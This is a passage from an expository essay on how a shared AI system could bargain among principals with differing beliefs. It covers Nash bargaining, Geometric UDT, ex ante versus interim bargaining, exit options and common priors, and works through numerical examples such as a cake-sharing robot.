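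Treutlein works through such a case, in which two players would get 3 each if they acted separately for their own benefit. The second player instead commits to an action that would leave the first with −3 and the second with 2 if they fail to agree. Measured from that threatened outcome, Nash's rule gives them gains of 5.5 and 2.75, so they end up with 2.5 and 4.75. The first player therefore gets less from the agreement than the 3 it would have got if there had been no threat and no agreement.

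Nash extended his bargaining theory to cover threats in 1953, but Treutlein argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to them. An agreement could define each party's outside option as what it would do for its own benefit without a deal, but someone would still have to establish what that is, and parties have a reason to exaggerate.

With three or more principals, there is a further problem: some of them could make a deal without the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, Nash's rule gives three players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The first two could guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have good reason to leave. The third player benefits greatly from their help but can do little for them in return. A drafter who checks only what each principal could get alone would miss this problem.

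### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, has made a more general case for products. Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, points out that Kelly betting and Nash bargaining use the same mathematics. Like Kelly's formula, Nash's rule maximises an expected logarithm, but of people's gains instead of wealth, and averaged over who you might turn out to be instead of what might happen. In both cases this is the same as maximising a geometric mean, in which each value has its probability as an exponent and you multiply the results:

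$$\prod_x f(x)^{P(x)}$$

Maximising the sum of the gains can favour one person without limit if their utilities are large enough. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same forecast, that Alice values a whole cake at 50, and that each of them values splitting it at 20. With equal weights, the sum is highest if Alice always gets the whole cake. The product is highest if she has a one-in-six chance of getting the whole cake and they otherwise split it, so that she expects 25 and Bob expects 16.7. The product is zero whenever someone gains nothing, so maximising it never leaves out anyone who could have gained.

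Garrabrant suggests that people evolved to think this way and that his own community, the rationality forum LessWrong, overemphasizes sums. He offers this as a hypothesis, without evidence, and the argument about fairness does not depend on it.

Commenters pointed out that geometric means make sense for quantities that can't fall below zero, such as coins in a jar, but utilities can be negative. One commenter replied that a bounded utility function can be shifted upwards until it is always positive. Another asked how far to shift it, because the size of the shift changes the result. If Alice's zero point were 30 points lower in the last example, maximizing the product would give her 15 and Bob 22.5.

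A third commenter described a coin toss that pays either one cent or 100 dollars. The geometric mean of the two prizes is one dollar, which is far too low a value for the toss. For someone who already has 1,000 dollars, the geometric mean of their total wealth after the toss is 1,048.81 dollars, so by this measure the toss is worth almost 49 dollars to them.

In bargaining, the zero point for each party's gains is its outside option, so the whole division depends on the outside options. The rule also has to exclude every outcome that is worse than someone's outside option, because two losses multiply to a positive number. With outside options of 28 and 20, for example, a robot that gave red cakes to Bob and green ones to Alice would leave each of them expecting 3. The product of their losses is 425, while the best acceptable deal scores only 0.35.

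### Hypotheses that bargain with each other

Nash's bargaining rule can be applied to parties that aren't people. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) applies it to one machine that is unsure what its makers value, and treats each hypothesis about their values as a party.

UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy using its initial probabilities and doesn't revise them when evidence arrives. This seems to conflict with learning what people want, and Demski uses a toy example to find out when it does.

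Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the machine will find out which within seconds of starting. If they value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The other product is worthless in each case. The best policy is to make whichever one humans turn out to value, which has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. An updateless machine therefore behaves as if it were learning.

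The conflict appears if each hypothesis also cares about what the machine would do in the universe where the other hypothesis is true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If they care about both universes equally, the values become:

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
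| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The updateless machine now always makes rainbows, even if it has overwhelming evidence that humans love puppies. One response would be to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy.

Demski's proposal treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Their outside option is the policy of a machine that updates on evidence, which in this example makes whatever humans value. The machine then picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this outside option. Always making rainbows is no longer acceptable, because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the machine keeps to the updating policy.

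The two hypotheses would have something to trade if each universe were better suited to the other product. Suppose rainbows were worth 50% more in the puppy universe, and puppies 50% more in the rainbow universe. Making the opposite of what humans value in each universe would then be worth 135 under the puppy hypothesis and 150 under the rainbow one. Both values are higher than under the updating policy, and Nash's rule selects this trade.

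The chosen policy also maximises ordinary expected value under some set of probabilities, which Demski calls the fair prior to distinguish it from the machine's honest prior. These probabilities act like the principals' starting weights. In the example without the bonus, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of 1/2. All four policies then tie, so the prior alone doesn't determine which one the machine should follow, just as a weight of 9/11 alone didn't determine the policy for Alice and Bob.

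### Objections to Geometric UDT

The main objection in the comments is that always making rainbows may be the right answer. If both hypotheses care about the two universes equally, it makes no difference which universe we are in, and rainbows are more valuable. Demski replied that this is correct if "half puppies, half rainbows" describes what people want, but not if it describes their uncertainty about their true values. In that case, Demski argued, bargaining gives a better result by their true values, whatever those are.

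That guarantee holds only relative to the updating policy. If humans really value rainbows in both universes, always making rainbows is worth 200, while the bargained policy is worth 100. So the choice is between the highest average and protection against a result that is worthless under one hypothesis. The argument for protection seems stronger when the parties are separate people, since Bob gets nothing from a high average if all of it comes from Alice's cake.

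Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by giving the machine preferences only about its own outputs in its actual universe. This would work if its makers could specify their values that way, but Demski worries that those values might not fit this form.

Direct opposites cause a different problem, which the post raises. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, neither can gain without the other losing. The product of gains is then zero for every acceptable policy, so the rule can't choose between these policies, even if all the other hypotheses could gain a great deal. Demski confirmed to a commenter that one such pair is enough. Treutlein's version of the rule avoids this by leaving parties that can't gain out of the product, while still requiring that they don't lose. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that every one has an opposite, no improvement on the outside option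 is possible.

A bargain may be easier to find between opposed principals than between opposed hypotheses if the principals make different predictions. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value winning a prize at 1 and losing it at −1. If they shared a forecast, no deal could give both of them an expected value above zero. With their original forecasts, a policy that gives Alice the prize after red and Bob the prize after green has an expected value of 0.8 for each of them.

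Using the hypotheses' probabilities as exponents does not favour unlikely hypotheses when gains are below 1, although one commenter worried that it would. Rescaling the gains to be larger than 1 multiplies every product by the same amount, so the option with the largest product stays the same. Demski described the choice of Nash's rule as "mostly out of habit", and another bargaining rule could replace it.

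### Bargaining with parties nobody has met

Principals may also be unsure who the other parties are. Treutlein studies an extreme case, in which agents try to cooperate from parts of the universe that can never affect one another. If they reason alike, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will too.

These agents can't negotiate, so each has to work out the same compromise on its own. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach a Pareto optimal result, at least when trade-offs vary smoothly. Nash's rule seems a likely choice because it is simple and has several independent justifications. Treutlein also found over ten times as many papers on Nash's rule as on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but concedes that this may be because Nash's came first.

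The size of the gains depends on what the agents believe about one another. In the simplest case there are two types of agent, equally common, with different goals. Each agent divides one unit of resources between the goals, and the benefit to a goal is the square root of what the agent spends on it. Let $p$ be the probability that each agent gives to another agent's being of its own type. If everyone works only for their own goal, an agent expects a benefit proportional to $p$. Under Nash's rule it expects $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, so the relative gain is

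$$\frac{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}{p}-1$$

Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. The gains then depend on the total resources $r$.

| Chance that another agent shares your type | Spent on the other goal (square root) | Gain (square root) | Gain (logarithm, $r=100$) | Gain (logarithm, $r=10^9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
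| 0.75 | 10% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square roots, the gain almost disappears well before the agents are certain that everyone is like them. Stuart Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". An agent that thinks the other type is rare expects little help from it. The other type likewise values the first agent's help less, so both give less under the compromise. When the other type is rare, halving its probability cuts the gain to about a quarter of its previous size.

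Logarithmic returns soften this because the first units spent on any goal are very valuable. Each agent then spends a share $1-p$ on the other goal, as a Kelly bettor would divide a stake. The percentages depend on where each utility scale has its zero, so they are better for comparing rows than columns.

The timing of the deal also matters. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, imagines the parties negotiating before any of them knows whether they will exist. If they are all equally likely to exist, they agree to help one another as much as if existence were certain, and there is no double decrease. The double decrease returns if agents that already exist make the decision, because they no longer care about cases in which they don't exist. It gets even worse if agents join only when they can see a benefit for themselves, which makes "no trade" their outside option.

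Treutlein also works out a case in which everyone has the same beliefs, but three quarters of agents are of type 1 and a quarter are of type 2. Without cooperation, the two types expect 0.75 and 0.25. Nash's rule, with the probabilities of the types as exponents, gives them about 0.92 and 0.39, an increase of about 23% for the majority and 55% for the minority. Equal exponents would give about 0.88 and 0.48. The choice of exponents matters here, unlike in the cake example, because the frontier is curved and has no corners.

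In the cake example, differences in belief create gains from a deal, because Alice and Bob disagree about something the robot will see and can bet on it. In Treutlein's model, such differences reduce the gains, because the agents disagree about how common the other type is, and each thinks the other has less to offer.

Agents who each thought the *other* type was more common would gain far more, with the square-root formula giving 216% at $p=0.25$. But Treutlein assumes a common prior, meaning that agents start from the same beliefs and differ only because each knows its own type. With two types and a large population, both types then can't think the other is more common. Two agents picked at random have at least an even chance of being the same type, whatever the true mix, so under a common prior the probability that agents assign to another agent sharing their type must average at least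 one half.

Treutlein calls the common prior unrealistic for humans and warns that dropping it could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis". Critch's principals have no common prior, so the figures in the table don't apply to them.

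## Bargaining before or after the evidence arrives

Alice and Bob could wait to bargain until the robot has reported the cake's colour. Suppose they use Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, and their outside options are worth zero. If they bargain before the robot looks, they choose the colour policy and each expects 27. If they bargain afterwards, they both know the colour and neither cares about it, so they only have to decide how to share the cake. Giving it all to one person makes the product zero, an even split makes it 400, and no mixture does better. They therefore split the cake evenly whatever its colour, and each gets 20.

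Each party expects to get 7 points less by waiting to bargain, even though they will know more by then, because they can no longer bet on the colour once they have seen it.

### Experts who want the same thing

In the cake example, the 7 points come from a bet that one person will lose. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) shows that waiting can also hurt people who have the same goals. In its model, a group of experts share one utility function but start with different beliefs about which of several theories is true. The experts have to choose a treatment, such as a drug or a public policy, and the status quo continues if they can't agree. Before the treatment starts, a dataset becomes public. The experts agree on how likely each theory makes each dataset, and they know one another's beliefs.

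Disagreements like this can persist despite a lot of data. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo cite research on the death penalty in which models that differ only in plausible assumptions give results ranging from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lives lost.

The experts can bargain ex ante, before seeing the data, over a rule that specifies a treatment for every possible dataset. In interim bargaining, they see the data, update their beliefs and then bargain over a single treatment. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo use Nash's rule in both cases and find that bargaining and Bayesian updating "do not commute", meaning that the order changes the result.

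In one example, two experts choose between an existing medical procedure and two new ones, A and B. Procedure A is best if theory A is true, and procedure B if theory B is true. Suppose the right new procedure is worth 2, the wrong one −3 and the existing one 0. One expert favours theory A, and the other is equally confident in theory B. Three upcoming tests each have an 80% chance of pointing to the true theory.

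If the experts bargain before the tests, they agree to use whichever procedure most of the tests support. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, so this rule has an expected value of $0.896\times2-0.104\times3=1.48$, whichever theory is true.

If the experts wait for the evidence before bargaining, each can veto a change. An expert accepts the rival procedure only if they now give the rival theory a probability above 60%. A 2–1 result is four times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong, and a 3–0 result is 64 times as likely. Whether either result moves an expert past 60% depends on how confident that expert was beforehand.

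| Initial confidence in own theory | Evidence needed to change the loser's vote | After a 2–1 result | After a 3–0 result | Value, whichever theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 to 1 | New procedure | New procedure | 1.48 |
| 80% | 6 to 1 | Existing procedure | New procedure | 1.00 |
| 95% | 28.5 to 1 | Existing procedure | New procedure | 1.00 |
| 98% | 73.5 to 1 | Existing procedure | Existing procedure | 0 |

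Two experts who are each 98% confident never change anything if they bargain after the tests. If they bargain beforehand, they readily agree to follow the test results, because each expects to be proved right. In an online appendix, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2022) describe this as a speculative bet, with each expert betting on the results that would support their own theory. Unlike Bob, the expert who loses this bet still benefits from it, because both experts want the patient to recover. As the number of tests grows, the value of the advance agreement approaches 2, the most that anyone could get.

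### Why sceptics gain weight

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo explain the difference with a "Nash planner", an imaginary decision-maker who would choose what the experts' bargain produces. Because the experts share a utility function, the planner can apply the weights implied by Nash's rule to their beliefs, and its own belief is the resulting weighted average. Expert $i$'s weight is again proportional to $1/g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gain over the status quo that the expert expects from the bargain, so experts who expect smaller gains count for more.

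The planner's weights after dataset $s$ depend on when the experts bargained:

$$\text{ex ante: } m_i(s)\propto\frac{p_i(s)}{g_i}\qquad\qquad\text{interim: } \hat m_i(s)\propto\frac{1}{\hat g_i(s)}$$

Here $p_i(s)$ is the probability expert $i$ gave to the data, and $\hat g_i(s)$ is the gain the expert expects from the interim bargain after updating. The ex ante formula is the shifting-weight rule, with starting weights proportional to $1/g_i$. Under the interim formula, experts gain no weight for having predicted the data.

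Suppose the experts are 80% confident and run only one test, which supports theory A. Expert A had given that result a probability of 0.68 and now gives theory A a probability of 0.94. Expert B had given the result 0.32 and now gives theory A 0.5. The ex ante weights are 0.68 and 0.32, so the planner's belief in theory A is $0.68\times0.94+0.32\times0.5=0.8$, enough to choose procedure A. An equal average of the updated beliefs would be only 0.72. Interim bargaining tends to make the planner's belief even lower, because expert B expects less from any treatment designed for theory A and so gets more than half the weight. In this example, expert B vetoes the change.

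Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove two general results for cases with two theories, informative data and a smoothly curved range of possible treatments. The first is that experts under-react to evidence in interim bargaining. When the data favour one theory strongly enough, the experts choose a treatment that performs worse under that theory than the one they would have agreed on in advance.

The other result is that interim bargaining is inadmissible, meaning some other rule does at least as well under every theory and better under at least one. The proof relies on a standard theorem that any admissible rule must be the best for some single prior, updated by Bayes' rule. With such a prior, the odds between the two theories would move exactly in proportion to the evidence. Under interim bargaining, the planner's odds also depend on how much each expert expects to gain, which changes with the data,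 so no single prior fits.

A weaker result has been proved for two experts and any number of theories. If the experts initially disagreed enough about which data would appear, interim bargaining is inefficient by their initial beliefs.

Waiting does not always do harm. The 70% row in the table shows no loss, which is possible because the experts choose from a short list of procedures instead of a smooth range. The proofs also require a shared utility function. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo only "suspect" that the results hold for people with different goals, and the cake example shows that inadmissibility, at least, does not always carry over. Splitting the cake is worse for both by their initial beliefs, but once the colour is known, no other division is better for both. The argument for bargaining early is therefore strongest when the principals want similar things and disagree about how to get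 them. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2023.

### Why they can't all gain by renegotiating

An early agreement helps only if the principals keep to it. They might, for example, all want to change it later. This can't happen under the shifting-weight rule, as long as they use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on what the machine observes.

The proof builds on the combined model with the hidden coin. The machine's policy $\pi$ is optimal in that model, so by Bellman's principle the rest of the policy must be optimal after every history $h$ that the machine can reach. As long as at least one principal with a positive starting weight gave $h$ a positive probability, this means that the rest of the policy maximises

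$$\sum_j v^j(h)\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j\mid h;\pi]$$

where $v^j(h)$ is principal $j$'s current influence. If some other plan gave every principal a higher updated expectation, it would also give a higher weighted sum, which is impossible. Hence no renegotiation can benefit everyone.

If every principal still has some influence, no change can help one without hurting another. A principal with no influence might still gain something, like Bob's clean car, without hurting the others.

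The proof doesn't cover news that reaches the principals but not the machine. If Alice and Bob read different newspapers after signing, they may come to disagree about something new and want another bet. It also doesn't cover a principal who decides that their whole model was wrong. An agreement could reasonably allow changes that all the principals approve.

### When the loser would rather leave

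If the cake turns out to be red, Bob would like to bargain again, because a fresh bargain would give him half the cake. Alice would refuse, since her share would fall from 30 to 20. But if Bob can leave and take something with him, her refusal may not be enough to hold him to the original bargain.

A principal who is losing may still have hope, as Principal 2 did in FrozenLake before the machine turned. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) simulate a market in which one trader correctly gives a recurring event a probability of 50% and another gives it 55%. Over 100 periods, the mistaken trader's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 of the total, and the overall harm equals that of a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption. This trader blames the losses on bad luck and still expects to own nearly everything in the end. A trader like this has little reason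 to leave while many observations remain. The temptation to leave is greatest near the end, or after a single decisive observation like the colour of the cake.

Suppose that after seeing the colour, either Alice or Bob could walk out and get something worth 10. The colour policy gives the loser nothing, so the loser would walk out and the policy would fail. They could respond in several ways.

**Enforcement.** If leaving is impossible, or the loser would forfeit a deposit of at least 10 by leaving, the colour policy survives and each principal still expects 27. In the model, enforcement has no downside because nobody ever forfeits the deposit. In practice, it also binds a principal who lost most of their influence because of a faulty sensor or a mistake in their model. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo point out that research journals and federal agencies increasingly hold researchers to analysis plans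 they wrote before seeing the data. Two governments that share a machine may have no higher authority to enforce their agreement.

**A guaranteed minimum.** The agreement could promise the loser an expected value of $x$, where $x$ is at most 20. The robot would do this by splitting the cake with probability $x/20$ and otherwise giving it all to the winner, who then expects $30-x/2$. Before the robot looks, each person expects

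$$0.9\left(30-\frac{x}{2}\right)+0.1x=27-0.35x$$

A minimum of 10 is just enough to keep the loser in the agreement. It lowers each party's expectation to 23.5, which is still more than the 20 they would each get by bargaining afterwards. At a minimum of 20, the robot always splits the cake, so there is no longer a bet.

A guarantee for only one side is a bad trade. If only Bob had a minimum of 10, his expectation would rise from 27 to 28 and Alice's would fall from 27 to 22.5, because Alice thinks she will probably have to pay, while Bob thinks he will probably never need the money. Principals who disagree strongly will therefore tend to expect large losses from guaranteeing each other a minimum.

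**A floor on influence.** Economists have worked out the best arrangement when people can leave at any time. In Beker and Espino (2015), *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, people with different beliefs share their incomes, but anyone may withdraw and live on their own income forever. Each person has a minimum weight at which they are just willing to stay, and this depends on current conditions and on their beliefs. Let $\tilde v^1$ be the influence that the shifting-weight rule would give to the first of two people, and let $\underline v^1$ and $\underline v^2$ be their minimum weights. The new influence is

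$$v^1=\begin{cases}\underline v^1 & \text{if }\tilde v^1<\underline v^1\\ 1-\underline v^2 & \text{if }\tilde v^1>1-\underline v^2\\ \tilde v^1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Influence thus follows the shifting-weight rule until someone is about to leave, and then shifts only as far as that person will accept. Everyone's consumption stays above some positive level, even if their beliefs are wrong, whereas the usual result is that people with correct beliefs end up with everything.

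However, the arrangement is optimal only among those that nobody would leave. Beker and Espino report that, for two people and a large class of differing beliefs, it is never fully Pareto optimal. When beliefs are fixed, this is because the shifting-weight rule would eventually push someone below their minimum.

A floor also makes the machine discard part of the record, so the order of the cakes now affects the result, as it does with half-sized Kelly stakes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal influence and agree on a floor of 0.1. The first red cake takes Bob to 0.1. A second would have taken him to about 0.01, but the floor keeps him at 0.1, so one green cake then restores him to 0.5. If the same three cakes had arrived with the green one first, he would have finished at 0.1.

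Drafters should also check what a floor on influence would give each party. A floor of 0.1 gives Bob none of a single red cake, because the robot ignores anyone with less than a third of the influence. Beker and Espino avoid this by working backwards from what each person needs to stay. An agreement for a shared machine could do the same, though the value of leaving might change as the machine acts. Leaving would be worth less to a government that had closed its own AI programme to join, and more to one that had learned how to copy the machine.

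Slowing changes in influence does not replace a floor, which limits how much influence a party can lose. Blume and colleagues compare similar restrictions in markets and note that a borrowing limit caps a trader's losses, while a transaction tax only slows them.

### Bargainers who each expect the upper hand

Principals may also disagree about how well they would do in later negotiations. If each side expects good terms later, each may hold out for them and delay a deal. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that whether this happens depends on how long the bargaining can go on.

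Two people have to divide a dollar that loses 30% of its value each day they fail to agree. Every day, chance picks one of them to make an offer, and each is certain that they will be picked on all future days. If tomorrow is the last day, whoever makes the offer then can take all the money left. Each person therefore expects to get $0.70 by waiting and won't accept less today. Satisfying both would take $1.40, but they have only $1 to divide, so they don't agree today.

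If they have four days, they won't agree on day 3, for the reason just given. So on day 2, each knows that refusing means waiting until day 4, when the dollar will have only $0.7^2=0.49$ of its day-2 value. Whoever makes the offer on day 2 can keep 0.51 and give the other 0.49. On day 1, each expects to be the one who keeps 0.51, but after a day's delay this is worth only $0.7\times0.51=0.357$. Both will accept less than half, so they agree on day 1.

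Yildiz proves that this holds generally. If both people will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately, however optimistic they are. Each knows that the other will be just as stubborn tomorrow, so there is little to gain from having a stronger bargaining position then. Optimism causes delay when it is about to end, for instance just before a deadline.

The theorem assumes that the bargainers know each other's beliefs and don't change them much while bargaining. In a later paper, Yildiz gives a different reason for delay. Each side may wait for evidence to convince the other side that the other side's bargaining position is weak. Alice and Bob would gain nothing by waiting for evidence of the cake's colour. If the cake is red, Alice gets all of it if they have already signed, but only half if she waits for the colour to prove her right. A principal who is sure of being right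 should want to sign before the evidence arrives, if the agreement can depend on that evidence.

Optimism about outside options is harder to overcome. Suppose the dollar loses only 10% a day, and each person is sure that they alone will be able to walk away with 0.60 tomorrow. Each then demands 0.54 today, and the two demands add up to 1.08, more than the dollar they have to split. Yildiz shows that more time to bargain does not help. Two governments that each expect to win a race to build AI could be in this position.

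Yildiz's bargainers can't make the division depend on who turns out to be right. If they could, they might agree today that whoever has the outside option tomorrow gets the whole dollar. Each would value that contract at 0.90, well above the 0.54 they expect from walking away, and neither would want to leave tomorrow. The governments could in principle have a shared machine carry out such a contract. But they would need an observation that shows who would have won the race without running it, and it is not obvious what that could be.

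## Finding out what the parties believe

In the cake example, everyone knows that Alice assigns red a 90% probability and Bob assigns it 10%. In a real negotiation, someone has to ask the parties for these figures, and the answers can mislead. The parties may lie, or they may differ only because they have seen different evidence, in which case they should share that evidence instead of betting.

### When disagreement should disappear

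*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that people who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's forecasts must agree, even if they based those forecasts on quite different evidence.

The proof starts from the possibilities that Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that Alice gives red 60%, then she gives red 60% in every one of them, whatever she has seen, so her average over all of them is also 60%. Bob's forecast equals his average for the same reason. Both averages use the same prior over the same possibilities, so the two forecasts must be equal.

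Knowing each other's forecasts isn't enough to make the parties agree. Suppose the cake is in one of four equally likely boxes, and it is red only if it is in box 1 or box 4. It is in box 1. Alice can tell only whether it is in one of the first two boxes or one of the last two, so she gives red a probability of one half. Bob can tell only whether it is in box 4, so he rules that box out and gives red a probability of one third. Each can work out the other's forecast, yet they still disagree. But Bob can't rule out box 3, and if the cake were there, Alice wouldn't know whether his forecast was one third or one. So Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his forecast.

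They will agree if they talk. When Bob announces one third, he tells Alice nothing new, and she still gives red a probability of one half. But if the cake had been in box 3, his announcement would have let her rule out box 4, and she would have given red no chance. So when she announces one half, Bob learns that the cake isn't in box 3, and he moves to one half too.

Exchanging reasons is usually quicker than exchanging forecasts. In an example of Aumann's, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each has tossed it privately. Someone who tossed it once and saw a head gives heads a probability of two thirds on the next toss. Someone who saw three heads and a tail gives the same probability, so neither can tell from the other's forecast alone how much evidence is behind it.

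### A willing opponent is a warning

If Alice and Bob share a prior, they should also stop wanting to bet. Milgrom and Stokey show why in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), using a numerical example that can be retold about a cake from one of five bakeries. The table gives the shared prior and what each person can tell in each case.

| Bakery | Chance of this bakery and a red cake | Chance of this bakery and a green cake | Alice can tell it is | Bob can tell it is |
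|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The cake comes from bakery 3. Alice thinks it is red with probability two thirds, and Bob thinks it is green with probability two thirds, so a one-dollar bet at even odds looks good to both. But Alice should consider when Bob would accept the bet. He would refuse if he knew it was bakery 1, where most cakes are red. So if Alice knew it was 1 or 2 and Bob accepted, she could infer that it was 2, where most cakes are green, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse if he knows it is 4 or 5. He therefore accepts only when he knows it is 2 or 3. Combined with what Alice knows, this leaves bakery 3, where red and green are equally likely. She then has no advantage, and should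 turn the bet down if she dislikes risk at all.

The general theorem allows traders to have different priors, provided they are risk-averse, have already made every trade their priors justify, and agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the cake were red or green. Private news then gives them no reason to trade again, as long as it is common knowledge that any proposed trade is acceptable to everyone. So if principals sign an ex ante Pareto optimal agreement and then read different newspapers, but interpret news in the same way, each should treat the other's eagerness for a new bet as a reason to decline it.

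### Whether priors can differ at all

Negotiable reinforcement learning needs principals whose priors differ. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that rational people can have different priors. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he asks what people should think about where their priors came from. He proposes a condition called pre-rationality, under which you should treat the fact that you ended up with a certain prior as evidence, and your prior should match what you would believe after taking that evidence into account.

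Two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If each thinks that nature could just as easily have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, then neither prior is evidence about its size, and pre-rationality requires them to agree. To keep disagreeing, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only where one was likelier, and that the other's prior doesn't independently track the truth in this way. Ordinary genetics doesn't support such a belief. If you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister didn't, that was chance, unrelated to whether optimism is justified.

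The argument has a gap because people may disagree about where their priors came from. According to the forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the argument is "not clearly right" but would be a strong reason for common priors if it were.

In the interview with Filan, Critch responded to this line of work that people fall far short of Aumann's conditions and "can only get .3 when the theorem requires a 1". For example, two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach a prediction about whether people will end up distressed, then stop without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In Critch's experience, talking longer always reveals some confusion or difference in information that explains a lasting disagreement.

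This is a fair answer to Aumann and, as a description of people, to Hanson. But it also counts against Critch's own theorem, which assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. If people usually misunderstand their disagreements, many of the bets that a shared machine settles will be about what words mean. Principals can avoid some of this by stating their disagreements as probabilities of particular sensor readings, for example the probability that the camera will report a hue below 20 instead of the probability that the cake is red.

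In practice, a drafter can ask whether Alice would change her forecast if she heard everything Bob knows. If she would, at least part of their disagreement is a difference in information. The drafter doesn't have to decide whether ideal reasoners would share a prior. Critch and Russell require only a "persistent disagreement", one that the machine couldn't resolve by mediating between the principals.

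### Mistaking information for a prior

Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 50% for red, and each gets a tip from a different baker who is right 90% of the time. Alice's baker tells her red and Bob's tells him green. If they submit 90% and 10% as their probabilities of red, the robot follows the colour policy and each expects 27 points. If they had compared tips first, the tips would have cancelled out and both would have gone back to 50%, where the colour policy is worth 15 to each and an even split is worth 20. So even though the robot follows the rule perfectly, each of them is 5 points worse off than with an even split, judged by what they know together.

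One-sided information is worse for the person without it. If Bob has already seen a green cake, Alice still expects 27 but is certain to get nothing. Critch gave Filan a similar example about their own interview. A guest agrees to use a recording service, assuming it protects privacy, while the host knows it doesn't. The guest has in effect lost a bet without realizing that the host already knew the answer.

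The simplest remedy is for the principals to share their evidence before they submit anything, but they may want something in return. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for what Bob knows, and lists the design of such a trade as an unsolved problem.

A small example shows what the parties can bargain over. Suppose the robot must fetch the cake from one of two shops, only one is open, and only Bob knows which. If the robot picks a shop at random and splits any cake it gets, Alice and Bob each expect 10. With Bob's help, they would each get 20. Alice gains from any deal that gives her more than 10, so Bob could push her starting weight down to one third. At that weight, an even split and giving Bob everything score the same, and choosing between them at random with equal odds would give Alice 10 and Bob 25 on average. Under Nash's rule, with outside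 options of 10 each, Bob would instead name the shop for no extra weight, because he needs the cake too.

The trade is awkward to carry out. Alice can't judge what Bob's information is worth until she has heard it, and then she no longer needs to give him extra weight for it. They could agree that Bob gets the extra weight only if the shop he names is open. This works for a fact that the robot will check anyway, but much of what governments know about each other wouldn't be checked in this way.

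Critch sketches another approach, in which each principal states their forecast as a function of the other's, and the machine looks for a pair of forecasts consistent with both functions. Suppose Alice's forecast would be halfway between 90% and Bob's, and Bob's would be halfway between 10% and Alice's. The only consistent pair is about 63% and 37%, and with equal weights the robot would then split the cake. But there can be many consistent pairs, and the method doesn't choose among them. For example, if each principal offered to adopt the other's forecast, any forecast they shared would be consistent.

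### Why it pays to lie about a forecast

Suppose Alice and Bob have shared all their evidence and still disagree, but the robot has to rely on what they report. The cake example shows that cheating is still a problem, even though the rule rewards accurate models. A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues liked the reward for accuracy on the grounds that it "eliminates the problem of cheating".

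Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes the chance is 90% but can report anything. The robot gives her the whole cake if her weight is more than twice Bob's, and gives it to him if his is more than twice hers.

| Alice reports for red | Red cake | Green cake | Alice really expects | Bob really expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All to Bob | Half each | 2 | 21 |
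| 5% to 20% | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| 20% to 55% | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 55% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |

If Alice reports 50% and the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If the cake is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which is too even for Bob to get it all, so they split it. Alice's expectation rises from 27 to 29, and Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

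Alice is acting like a bidder in a sealed-bid auction who offers only slightly more than the next-highest bid. Bob cares so little about what happens if the cake is red that Alice can win it in that case with a forecast well below 90%. The higher her forecast, the more she gives up if the cake is green, so she has no reason to go higher than she must.

Bob can do the same. If both consider reporting 50%, they face this choice, with Alice's expected value first:

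| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice reports 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

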